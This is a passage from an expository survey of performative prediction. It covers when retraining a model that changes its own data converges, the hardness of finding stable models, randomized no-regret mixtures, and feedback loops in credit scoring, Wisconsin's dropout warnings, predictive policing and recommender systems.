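Perdomo and colleagues also show that the theorem fails if any one of its assumptions is missing. In their example without curvature, the loss is βyθ, where θ can be anything from −1 to 1 and the outcome y always equals εθ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so the best fit is always at one end of the range. If the current θ is positive, y is positive and the next θ is −1. That makes y negative, so the θ after that is 1, and retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting there.

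Without curvature in the loss, the data's reaction sends the model to the opposite extreme, however small ε is. In ordinary learning, a lack of curvature may slow training but doesn't prevent it from reaching a best model. The usual remedy is to add a penalty such as (γ/2)θ², which gives the loss curvature. The next model is then −ρ times the current one, or the end of the range if that value falls outside it, so repeated retraining shrinks the model towards zero when ρ is below 1. The penalty changes the problem, so the stable model of the penalized loss is usually only an approximate answer to the original one.

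Without smoothness, the loss can have a kink, where a tiny change in the data flips the slope. Perdomo and colleagues build an example from a version of the hinge loss, a common loss for classifiers that is flat on one side of a corner and sloped on the other. They add a penalty to give it plenty of curvature. With ε = 0.1, retraining from θ = 2 gives −5, retraining from −5 gives 2, and the cycle repeats forever.

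Without a limit on sensitivity, retraining may have no stable model to converge to. Suppose the outcome is 0 when θ is at least one half and 1 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error between θ and the outcome. If θ starts at 1, the outcome is 0, so retraining sets θ to 0. The outcome is then 1, so retraining sets θ back to 1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. No value of θ equals the outcome it produces. An arbitrarily small step across one half changes the outcome by a full unit, so no finite ε bounds the sensitivity.

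Bounded sensitivity ensures that a stable model exists, even if ε is large, provided that the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within a closed, bounded range. Like the 1954 argument about polls, this result offers no way to find the stable model. Retraining finds it reliably only when ρ is below 1. When ρ is 1 or more, the models can diverge to infinity.

### A simulated credit market

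To test the theorem, Perdomo and colleagues ran repeated retraining on their simulated loan applicants, who game the classifier more as ε rises. Applicants can lower three features: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of property loans. About 45% of people in the data had defaulted. The bank used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, with a penalty on large weights to provide curvature. In each round it trained on all the records as the applicants had altered them, so there was no sampling error.

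Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a second version with only two features, the stable model was close to the performative optimum when ε was small, and the models oscillated when ε was large.

The guarantee covers very little of this. With the penalty Perdomo and colleagues used, γ was about 0.054 and β at least 2, so ρ is certain to be below 1 only if ε is below about 0.027. Of the values they tried for exact retraining, only 0.01 qualified. At that value, an applicant responds to a weight of 1 by changing the feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation, which few banks would notice. They also tried gradient descent, which takes one small step per deployment instead of fitting a new model in full. None of the values of ε met the condition for its guarantee, but it still converged when ε was small. The theorem covers the worst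 case for a given ε, β and γ, and the simulated applicants' responses were evidently milder.

The simulation uses real financial records, but the researchers made up the applicants' reactions, so it doesn't show how sensitive real applicants are. Kehrenberg and colleagues say this is normal in the field and that they know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. Collecting one would mean deploying many different models on real people, which could be expensive or unethical, and the dataset would cover only the models deployed.

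### Learning from samples, and when to deploy

A real bank sees only a finite number of applicants. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining on samples still works if the ratio ρ is below one half, although the models are only guaranteed to reach and stay within a small region around the stable model. This can also take a very large number of samples. With ten features and one outcome, halving the size of the region multiplies the sample required in each round by 2¹¹, or 2,048.

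Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid this cost by using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training large models. It looks at one case at a time and nudges the parameters in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that case. In ordinary learning, it makes no difference when the new parameters go into use. In performative prediction, it matters a great deal, because updating the parameters privately leaves the data alone and deploying them changes the data. This leaves two natural strategies:

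- Greedy deployment puts every update into use immediately. The travel-time app would change its model after each trip.
- Lazy deployment makes many updates on data from the current model before releasing a new one. The app would collect several days of trips first, and would wait longer before each successive release.

Greedy and lazy deployment both converge to the stable model when ρ is below 1. Under greedy deployment, the expected squared distance from the stable model falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of cases, as in ordinary learning, but with γ − εβ replacing γ in the formula. In the coin example, feedback reduces this effective curvature from 2 to 1.5. As ρ approaches 1, the effective curvature falls to zero and greedy deployment becomes very slow. Lazy deployment slows less because it solves an ordinary learning problem on a fixed data distribution between releases,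 so each release comes close to a full round of retraining.

Lazy deployment also needs far fewer releases than greedy deployment. Suppose the number of cases between releases grows with the square of the release number. Ignoring constants, reducing the squared distance to 0.0001 then takes about 100 releases with lazy deployment and about 10,000 with greedy deployment. Lazy deployment uses more cases in total, although the difference narrows if the number of cases between releases grows faster. Fewer releases are useful because each one can be technically difficult and forces users to adapt again.

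The experiments matched the theory on which strategy suits which problem. In the credit simulator, with applicants arriving one at a time, greedy deployment did better at ε = 0.001, where the guarantee holds. At ε = 100, far outside the guaranteed range, lazy deployment did much better, and waiting longer between releases helped further.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the full distribution converges when ε is below γ/(β + γ), a stricter limit than the γ/β for exact retraining. They didn't know whether gradient descent needed the stricter limit or whether a better proof could remove it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that the limit is γ/β for both.

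### Generalizing from people who have already reacted

These results assume that the institution draws new cases from the whole reacting population in every round, but often it can learn from only one group. A company might test a route planner on drivers in San Francisco, retrain it as those drivers change their routes, and then release it to the whole Bay Area, where people will also react to it. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model trained this way will work on everyone else.

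Upper limits on the error hold with high probability when the loss is strongly convex and people's reaction to the model has bounded sensitivity. Part of each limit comes from ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part grows with m/n, the share of people in the sample whose data changed in response to the model. A larger sample does not reduce this part if the same share of people keeps reacting.

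In the worst case, the sample's reactions make the predictions come true while the wider population's reactions make them false. For example, San Francisco's drivers might follow the app faithfully while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. The company's test results would then keep improving even though the model would fail on release. Nothing suggests that real drivers behave this way, but a proof that assumes so little about how people react has to allow for it.

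Rodemann and colleagues advise keeping the first model and using the later rounds of data to predict the shift it will cause. This seems at odds with the case for retraining, but the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, has the tightest guarantee of any in the sequence. The later data can be used to estimate how many people react. If 2%, 5% and 3% of test users changed their behaviour in three successive rounds, the company can pool the figures and estimate the response at about 3.3%, where a cautious calculation would use the maximum of 5%. The advice applies when there is one sample and no knowledge of how people react. It concerns only the guarantee, and a later model may well perform better in practice.

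Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the size of these limits with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed feature two weeks later. Treating those changes as reactions to a model that allocates job training, they calculated with 95% confidence that the model's loss on the population would exceed its training loss by at most 0.3. Of this, 0.29 came from the 3% who changed and 0.01 from sampling. The loss is logarithmic, and a forecaster who gives everyone a 50% chance scores 0.69, so 0.3 is a wide margin. The records don't contain past predictions, and the researchers present the calculation only as an illustration.

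### When people respond gradually

The convergence results so far all use the distribution map, which ignores any lasting effects of earlier models. They also assume that people have finished adapting before the next round of training. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a change to a navigation system, but loan applicants may take years to work out how a new model treats them. Waiting that long may be impractical for an institution that has to learn from real deployments, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution.

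Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop both assumptions. They replace the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the previous data distribution as well as the new model:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

In one version, a fixed fraction of the population responds to the current model in each round and the rest stay as they were. Suppose half of the borrowers in the lending example respond each year. The first model still predicts 7%, but 8.05% default instead of 9.1%. The default rate rises to 8.7% and then 9.2% over the next two years. It still settles at 10%, but each round closes only 35% of the remaining gap, compared with 70% when everyone responds.

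In another version, several groups learn about the model at different speeds. The best-informed group responds to the current model, the next group to the previous one, and so on. Brown and colleagues use this to represent unequal access to information. Applicants in the slowest group always adapt to rules the bank has already replaced, so they can do worse than others even with the same finances.

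In this setting, a model and a distribution form a stable pair if the model is the best fit to the distribution and the distribution stays the same while that model is in use. To ensure that the data settle under a fixed model, Brown and colleagues require the transition map to have a sensitivity ε below 1 with respect to both the model and the previous data. Otherwise, the data could alternate between two distributions even if the same model were deployed every time.

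That requirement is not enough for retraining to converge. In the paper's counterexample, the loss is squared error and each new outcome is 1 + εz + εθ, where z is the previous outcome and θ is the current model. Retraining sets the model equal to the latest outcome, so the model after θ is 1 + 2εθ. If ε is 0.6, the models are 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing. Without the εz term, the ratio ρ would be 0.6 for the same ε, and retraining would converge to 2.5.

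Memory in the data amplifies the response to the model. If the institution keeps one model in place at ε = 0.6, the outcome drifts until it reaches 2.5 + 1.5θ. Raising θ by one unit therefore raises the outcome by 0.6 at first but by 1.5 in the long run. In general, the long-run response is ε/(1 − ε), which is below 1 only if ε is below one half, the same threshold below which retraining converges. Someone who measured only the first-round response of 0.6 would wrongly conclude that retraining converges.

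Waiting longer between rounds of retraining wouldn't help in this example, because it is the long-run response that is too strong. When the response is weak enough, waiting works but is usually unnecessary. Brown and colleagues compare ordinary retraining with a delayed version that keeps each model in place until the data have nearly settled. Both converge under similar conditions, but the guaranteed rate is much faster for ordinary retraining. The exception is the example of groups with different access to information, where the two methods need about the same number of rounds and the delayed version trains fewer models, which helps if training takes a lot of resources. Brown and colleagues also prove that every stable pair lies near an optimal one, as in the simpler theory, when the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data respond too abruptly.

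*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend in any way on all the models deployed so far, as they might on a music platform where years of recommendations have shaped what people listen to. It calls a sequence of models stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced.

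## What happens when the model's influence is strong

The convergence theorem covers only models whose influence on the data is weak enough that ρ is below 1. The limit can be exceeded when people respond smoothly but strongly, so that a small change in the parameters shifts the data a lot. It can also be exceeded when their response jumps, as when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted risk is above a cutoff, and then no finite ρ describes the response. Research from 2026 shows that a single stable model can be extremely hard to find under strong influence, but that an institution can still reach a looser kind of stability by switching at random among several models. This stability does not guarantee that the predictions are useful.

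### Searching for one stable model

Retraining can fail to converge as soon as ρ reaches 1. Suppose a model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, the outcome is always 0.6 − θ, and the loss is squared error. Retraining replaces θ with 0.6 − θ, so a model that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.5, then back to 0.1, and keeps alternating indefinitely. The stable model is 0.3, halfway between the two values.

A different search finds it easily. If the institution deploys 0.5, the best fit to the resulting data is 0.1, so there is a stable model below 0.5. If it then deploys 0.25, the best fit is 0.35, so there is a stable model between 0.25 and 0.5. Each test halves the range. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar method works for any number of parameters if ρ is at most 1. The stable model then never lies in the opposite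 direction from where retraining would move the current model, so each test rules out all the models on that side.

This rule breaks down when ρ is above 1 and there are several parameters. With two parameters, for example, retraining may move the model in a widening spiral around the only stable model, so each test points away from it. With a single parameter, halving the range still works, for the same reason that at least one election forecast must come true if voters respond continuously.

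Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is even slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but the proof that one exists gives no fast way to find it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium in a game whose players' interests are not simply opposed. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as that one, meaning that a fast general method for either would give a fast method for the other. Nobody has found such a method, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

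The result holds even for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model. If the institution accepts any model that no other model beats by more than 0.001 on the same data, hard cases exist with ρ no higher than about 1.07. With a tolerance below 0.001, hard cases exist with ρ even closer to 1.

The proof hides a hard problem inside a mild-looking reaction. Let H be a rule that turns one list of numbers into another, chosen so that it is hard to find a list that H leaves unchanged. Now suppose that deploying a model θ always produces the data point

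(1 − λ)θ + λH(θ),

where λ is a small fraction. Under squared loss, retraining moves the model to exactly this point. The model is therefore stable only if H(θ) = θ, and anyone who could find the stable model could solve the hard problem. Since λ is small, the data mostly echo the model, which keeps ρ barely above 1. The disadvantage of a small λ is that one has to find the stable model more precisely to learn anything about H.

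In the linear version, finding the stable model is hard because the parameters have limits, such as each having to stay between 0 and 1. Without these limits, it would only require solving a set of linear equations.

The theorem is also about worst cases. A bank with a ρ of 1.2 may have an easy problem, and retraining may even converge. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether finding a stable classifier is hard when applicants game it in the standard way, and they suspect it may be easier because such reactions have more structure. They prove it is hard if the bank also sets the cost of gaming, for example through audits and penalties.

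### Cutoffs and the Wisconsin early-warning system

If the outcome's response to the prediction jumps, there may be no stable model. This happens in the threshold example, where the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Institutions create jumps whenever they act on a cutoff. For example, if a doctor treats every patient whose estimated risk is above a fixed level, two nearly identical patients on either side of that level will have different prospects.

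Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran a system of this kind, the Dropout Early Warning System, from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools saw green next to the names of low-risk pupils, yellow for moderate risk and red for high risk.

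Pupils just above and just below a cutoff have nearly the same predicted risk but different labels, so if the label has no effect, the two groups should graduate at nearly the same rate. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, made this comparison, known as a regression discontinuity design, using nearly a decade of records. They estimated that the high-risk label raised a pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. The study could not rule out that the label had no benefit, even in schools that actively used the system.

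The label may have led to little extra help. Schools could choose whether to look at the scores, and about two thirds regularly did. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo cite the Wisconsin study as empirical evidence that the likelihood of graduation jumps at the cutoff. This overstates the result, because the study found only a possible jump, whose size may be zero.

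The whole state's data can change gradually even if the label causes a real jump in each pupil's chance of graduating. Suppose a small change to the model moves 1% of a grade of 65,000 pupils into the red category, and the label raises each one's chance of graduating by five percentage points. Then about 33 more pupils graduate, and a smaller change to the model would move fewer pupils. The state's data jump only if many pupils cross the cutoff together, for example because the model gives them all the same score. The threshold example is the extreme case, in which everyone gets the same prediction.

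Wisconsin's scores were accurate but not especially useful. Of the pupils labelled low-risk, 97% graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high-risk. The researchers argue that data on schools and districts alone would have identified pupils for extra help just as well. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predicting risk from data on whole schools or districts was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

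### Stability from a mixture of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness result and the jumps by letting the institution choose at random among several models. Their proof relies on online learning, the study of learners that repeatedly deploy a model, see a case and update the model. Results in this field are proved without assuming anything about where the cases come from.

The standard measure of success in online learning is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single fixed model that would have done best on the same cases. A learner has no regret if its average regret per round falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next case. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes meets this standard when the loss is convex. Refitting the model to all past data also meets it if the loss has enough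 curvature.

Suppose that an institution runs such a learner and then, as in Perdomo's forecasting method, handles each new case with one of its past models picked at random, each equally likely. Farina and Perdomo call this a uniform mixture and prove that it is stable, whatever the distribution map. This means that no fixed model would have a noticeably lower expected loss on the data that the mixture produces. The argument has four steps:

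1. In each round, the institution deploys a model and sees a case drawn from the data that this model produces. The reacting population is just one of the opponents that the learner's guarantee already covers.
2. So, over all rounds, the deployed models did nearly as well as any fixed model would have done on the same cases.
3. Each case was a random draw from the data its model produces. Lucky and unlucky draws cancel out on average, so the comparison also holds for expected losses.
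4. Using the mixture amounts to picking a past round at random and repeating it. Its expected loss is therefore the average over the rounds, and no fixed model can beat it by more than the average regret.

None of these steps assumes anything about how people respond.

The threshold example shows how the choice of learner matters. If the institution fits each model only to the latest data, its predictions cycle between 1 and 0 as before, and its squared loss is 1 in every round. A fixed prediction of one half would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same outcomes, so regret grows by 0.75 per round, and the mixture of these models is not stable.

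If the institution fits each model to all past data, it predicts the average of the past outcomes. Starting from 1, it predicts 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. The average loss is 0.44 after ten rounds and about 0.253 after a thousand. Later predictions are still off by one half or slightly more, because the outcome is 0 when the prediction is one half and 1 when it is just below. But the outcomes split evenly between 0 and 1, and the best fixed prediction for such outcomes is one half, with a loss of 0.25.

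That is the lowest performative risk possible in the threshold example, so the stable mixture is also optimal in the limit. This is not true in general. In the bus company example, gradient descent, like retraining, ends with no buses, the worst choice for both the company and its passengers. A stable mixture only means that the institution has no reason to retrain, and it can still be wrong about every case and benefit nobody.

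This theorem doesn't contradict the hardness result because a stable mixture is easier to find than a single stable model. A single stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, but the mixture corresponds to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which players reach on average by using no-regret learners. Using a mixture makes decisions random, so a bank may give different scores to two applicants with identical records because it happened to pick different models for them.

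The same argument works when several institutions influence the same data, such as navigation apps that send drivers onto the same roads. Earlier guarantees required the square root of the sum of the institutions' squared ratios to be below 1. Ten apps with a ratio of 0.4 each would fail this test, at about 1.26, although each would pass on its own. Farina and Perdomo need only assume that every app uses a no-regret learner. The stable mixture is then over the apps' joint history, so each draw gives the models that all ten used in the same round.

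### Fewer deployments

A no-regret learner can need many deployments. If the loss is convex but has no guaranteed curvature, the average regret under gradient descent shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of deployments. Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.01 takes about 10,000 deployments, but a large social media platform may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

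Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a later method that collects more data from each deployment and uses it to rule out part of the range of possible models. The number of deployments is roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of one over the tolerance, or about 46 for a model with ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, again ignoring constants and smaller factors. They also prove that, for high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case.

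Their method can also produce a single stable model when ρ is at most 1. The institution averages the parameters of the models in the mixture that the method produces, and the resulting model is stable. This works at ρ = 1, where retraining can cycle. It also helps when ρ is just below 1 because, unlike in ordinary retraining, the number of deployments doesn't depend on how close ρ is to 1. Averaging fails in the threshold example, where the average model predicts about one half and the outcome is 0 or 1.

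### When part of the outcome is beyond the model's control

On a video site that promotes what it expects people to watch, watch time depends partly on the model's predictions and partly on the quality of each video, which the model doesn't change. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what retraining does in this situation. In his basic model, the average outcome for each video is

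a × signal + b × prediction.

The signal is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as quality. The positive weight a measures the signal's strength, and b measures the strength of the model's feedback.

Retraining picks a new prediction f for each video. Hardt adds a penalty δf² to the squared loss, which discourages large predictions. If m is the video's average watch time under the current model, the best f minimises (f − m)² + δf². The slope of this expression is 2(f − m) + 2δf, which is zero when f = m/(1 + δ). Putting in the formula for m gives the update rule:

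next prediction = (a × signal + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ).

This rule leaves a prediction unchanged when it equals a/(1 + δ − b) times the signal. Each round multiplies the distance from that prediction by b/(1 + δ), which plays the role of ρ here. Deployment may change how often each video appears without affecting the rule, as long as each video still gets some viewers, because the best prediction for a video depends only on that video's own average.

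The table applies the rule to a video whose signal is 10 minutes, with a = 0.1 and a first prediction of zero.

| b | δ | Distance multiplied each round by | Predictions in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.7, … settling at 10 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, … growing without limit |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.88, 1.16, … settling at 2 |

With b = 0.9, the model's influence has nine times the weight of quality, yet retraining still converges to the signal. The error shrinks by a tenth each round, so it takes 44 rounds to fall below 1% of its initial size. With b = 1.5 and no penalty, the prediction passes 100 minutes by the tenth round. Any error in the first model grows by half each round, so an early favourite can stay ahead of better videos forever.

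A penalty of 1 stops this growth, and the prediction settles at 0.2 times the signal. Hardt points out that the penalty controls feedback here, whereas its usual purpose in machine learning is to stop a model from fitting the quirks of its sample. A large enough δ makes retraining converge however large b is.

The penalty keeps the videos in the right order but makes the predictions too low. A video with a signal of 5 minutes gets a prediction of 1 minute, so it still ranks below the 10-minute video, which gets 2. But the 10-minute video's actual watch time is then 0.1 × 10 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 minutes, twice the prediction. This may not matter to a site that only needs to rank videos. A bank that sets interest rates from predicted default rates needs accurate predictions, and so does a school that offers help to students above a fixed level of predicted risk.

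If only the ranking matters, the site can replace the penalty with normalization, rescaling the whole set of predictions to a fixed size after each round. Each retraining adds a little of the signal to a scaled copy of the previous predictions, so the signal accumulates while the first model's errors fade. Hardt proves that the predictions approach the signal's proportions for any positive a and any b of zero or more, unless they start out exactly opposite to the signal. Convergence is slower when feedback is stronger. With a = 0.1 and b = 1.5, each round multiplies the error (the tangent of half the angle between predictions and signal) by at most 1.5/1.6, or about 0.94. If two videos have signals of 0.8 and 0.6 and the first model swaps them, the site ranks them correctly after 11 rounds.

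### What a penalty can erase

The site could also make retraining converge by capping its predictions, but the capped model would be useless for ranking. Suppose that b = 1.5, there is no penalty, and predictions can't go above 60 minutes. Retraining and gradient descent then both raise every video's prediction to 60, where the model is stable. A penalty preserves the ranking because it changes the training objective.

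Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding a penalty until ρ falls below 1 can eliminate the meaningful equilibria, the stable models one would want to find. As an invented example, suppose people join a new messaging app only if they expect others to. If the published forecast is that a share f of the town will join, the share that does is 3f² − 2f³. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% all come true. At its steepest, the response rises by 1.5 points for each point of forecast, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.5 to bring ρ below 1. But once the penalty exceeds 0.125, the only stable forecast left is zero, so retraining would converge to a forecast that nobody joins, and nobody would.

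Hardt doesn't address this objection directly, but his results partly answer it. If the outcome contains a signal that the model doesn't control, and the feedback is linear and equally strong for every item, the penalty shrinks that signal without destroying it. The messaging app has no such signal, because nobody joins if the forecast is zero.

Hardt also shows how to undo the shrinkage. In the last row of the table, the predictions go from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.875. The second increase is 0.75 times the first, and multiplying 0.75 by 1 + δ gives b = 1.5. From b, the site can calculate the signal's contribution and then the stable prediction for the original loss, without the penalty. The site needs no experiment, provided that nothing else changed between the rounds. The hardness result does not apply here because Hardt's model is linear and sets no limits on the predictions.

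The recovered stable prediction is not always useful. With a = 0.1 and b = 1.5, it is −0.2 times the signal. The site would predict −2 minutes for the 10-minute video and −1 for the 5-minute one, so it would rank the worse video higher. These predictions are stable in theory, since 0.1 × 10 + 1.5 × (−2) = −2, but watch time can't be negative. The penalised model is better, even though it underestimates every watch time by half.

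These results rely on Hardt's basic model, which assumes that people react in proportion to the prediction, that they react only to the current model, and that the prediction for one video doesn't affect how long people watch another. The first assumption fails if people's response depends on whether the prediction passes a cutoff, and the last fails if videos compete for a visitor's time. Hardt relaxes several of these conditions. The prediction for one video can affect how long people watch another as long as the feedback is linear, and for yes-or-no outcomes the response can be curved if the loss function has a matching curve. The signal and feedback can also change over time, although the predictions may then never settle.

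The ranking is reliable only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose video A has a signal of 10 minutes and b = 0.5, while video B has a signal of 5 minutes and b = 1.5, perhaps because B appeals to people who watch whatever is at the top of the page. With a = 0.1 and a penalty of 1, A settles at 0.67 minutes and B at 1 minute, so the worse video ranks higher. With a penalty of 3, A settles at 0.29 minutes and B at 0.2, so A ranks higher again. The site would have to estimate b separately for each video to know how large a penalty it needs.

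## Loops that amplify themselves in policing, recommendation and generated text

Hardt's results on retraining depend on a signal that reaches the data regardless of what the model predicts. Many institutions lack one because they collect data only where the model's decisions lead them. A bank, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes these data-collection loops from outcome loops such as the earlier lending example, where the decision changes what the borrower does. A loop that changes only what gets recorded can still make a model's predictions very inaccurate, even if nobody changes their behaviour or intends the model to have any influence.

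### Patrols go where the records are

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. Some records come from residents who call the police, and others from officers who see an offence while on patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls these reported and discovered incidents. Officers can discover incidents only where the software has sent them, and the software then learns from what they find.

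The paper builds on a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who applied the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system used by the Los Angeles police, to drug crime in Oakland. They used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. The algorithm kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from those estimates.

Ensign and colleagues model predictive policing as an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. Each district's chance of a patrol is therefore its share of the recorded crimes.

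Suppose first that a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either district. The records settle at a random split, and which splits are likely depends on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. If it starts with 100 of each, the final split usually lies within seven points of even, but even then it reflects the starting balls and chance, so the records can't show that the districts are the same.

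Now suppose that a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so B should get 52.4% of them. If B has that share of the records, it gets the same share of the patrols, but each of its patrols is also more likely to find a crime, so 54.8% of the new records come from B. The difference between the districts affects the records twice, through the number of patrols and through how often each patrol finds a crime. B's share therefore keeps rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100% with probability 1.

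A's share of patrols approaches its limit very slowly in this model, because A's records grow roughly as the 10/11 power of B's. For that share to fall from a half to a tenth, B's records would have to multiply about 31 billion times. If the rates were 10% and 20%, an 81-fold increase would be enough. Forgetting old records also speeds up the drift, because new records then always make up a sizeable part of the file.

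PredPol trains only on a limited window of recent data. To imitate this, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing in every round. They ran the urn on the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, starting with 609 balls for one and 379 for the other. The estimated drug incidents per day were 3.69 and 2.82, so the first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share climbed towards 100%.

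Residents' reports weaken the loop because they enter the urn wherever the officer goes, much like the signal in Hardt's model. The paper gives a formula for the final split when the records mix reported and discovered incidents. With rates of 10% and 11%, and residents who report crimes at the true rate, the formula gives these results:

| Weight of residents' reports in the records | Final share of patrols in district A |
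|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% (the correct split) | 47.6% |

With equal weights on the two kinds of record, the busier Oakland district gets about 60% of the patrols instead of 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports alone don't remove the error. But for a department that relies heavily on calls from residents, the table suggests an error of a few percentage points rather than a runaway loop.

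The correction uses the probability that the department patrolled each district, which it already knows. Suppose that officers spend 900 days out of 1,000 in A and find 90 crimes there, and spend 100 days in B and find 11. The raw records show about eight times as many crimes in A as in B. If the department keeps each record from A with 10% probability and each record from B with 90% probability, about 9 and 9.9 remain, which is the true ratio of 10 to 11. The urn model makes the same correction by having an officer who finds a crime draw a second ball and add a new one only if the two colours differ.

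Discarding records is wasteful, since only 19 of the 101 survive in this example. The department could instead keep them all and weight each one by the inverse of the probability of the patrol that produced it, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Either way, it can filter the data before they reach the software, without changing the software itself. Ensign and colleagues tried the filter on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years. The allocation of patrols varied wildly from run to run without the filter, but with it the allocation was noisy around the correct split.

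The correction assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate in every district. If they overlook half of the offences in district A, the corrected records settle on the ratio of recorded crime, which still understates crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and say their correction may fail when it is. The urn model also leaves out deterrence.

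### Recommenders that learn from what they showed

A recommender system, such as the one that fills the front page of a video site, also learns mostly from how users respond to the items it shows them, and it gets little data on the items it leaves out. As a result, it can misjudge users' tastes even when those tastes stay the same. Its choices can also change what users like.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, adding ten new items at every step. Each item has a fixed value for each user, who can see 98% of that value on average before choosing. At each step, every user picks one item they haven't had before, based on its visible value and its place in the list. An item in tenth place needs about six times the appeal of the one in first place.

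The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender. One promotes popular items, one matches items' attributes to a user's profile, one uses the choices of a user's friends, and one, matrix factorization, infers hidden dimensions of taste from which users chose which items. As benchmarks, they added a recommender that lists items at random and an ideal one that has access to every item's true value for every user. They ran each in two ways, training it once halfway through the run or retraining it at every step after a short initial period.

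To measure how alike people's behaviour became, they paired each user with the one the recommender rated most similar and calculated the overlap in each pair's choices. If two users have each watched 40 films and 20 of those are the same, they have watched 60 different films between them, so their overlap is 20 out of 60, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat anyway, so the study subtracts the overlap the same pairs would have had under the ideal recommender.

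When the system trained only once, the overlap between users' choices rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With retraining at every step, all four recommenders pushed the overlap above the ideal, and it kept growing each round without benefiting users. Users who got the least value from their choices also tended to have the most excess overlap. The researchers suggest that people with unusual tastes suffer most, because a recommender that represents taste with few dimensions describes them poorly. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same process for disadvantaged groups, whose recommendations get worse over time.

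None of these recommenders is designed to change people's tastes, and in the simulation tastes stay fixed. People choose from what is near the top of the list, and the next model is trained on those choices as if they were preferences. Chaney and colleagues point out that this also distorts tests of new recommenders. A log collected under one system favours similar systems, so a company that compares candidates on old logs may pick the one most like its current system. In a preliminary trial, weighting, the same general remedy as in policing, increased the value users got and reduced the excess overlap.

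The evidence comes from ten simulated worlds per setting, with a hundred users in each. *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on a simulation tool for recommender systems, rebuilt the experiment from the published description and ran 400 trials of each recommender. The results were qualitatively similar, with far more homogenization under repeated training. The replication shows that the result isn't an accident of one program or a few random draws, but it keeps the original assumptions about how people choose, so it can't show that real users behave this way.

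*T-RECS* then added creators who make more of whatever has recently attracted clicks. Individual creators narrowed their output under every recommender, even the random one, so their pursuit of clicks was enough to cause narrowing. They narrowed it most when the system promoted popular items or friends' choices. The paper also warns that results varied a great deal between runs and that narrowing isn't always bad, since a creator may have found an audience.

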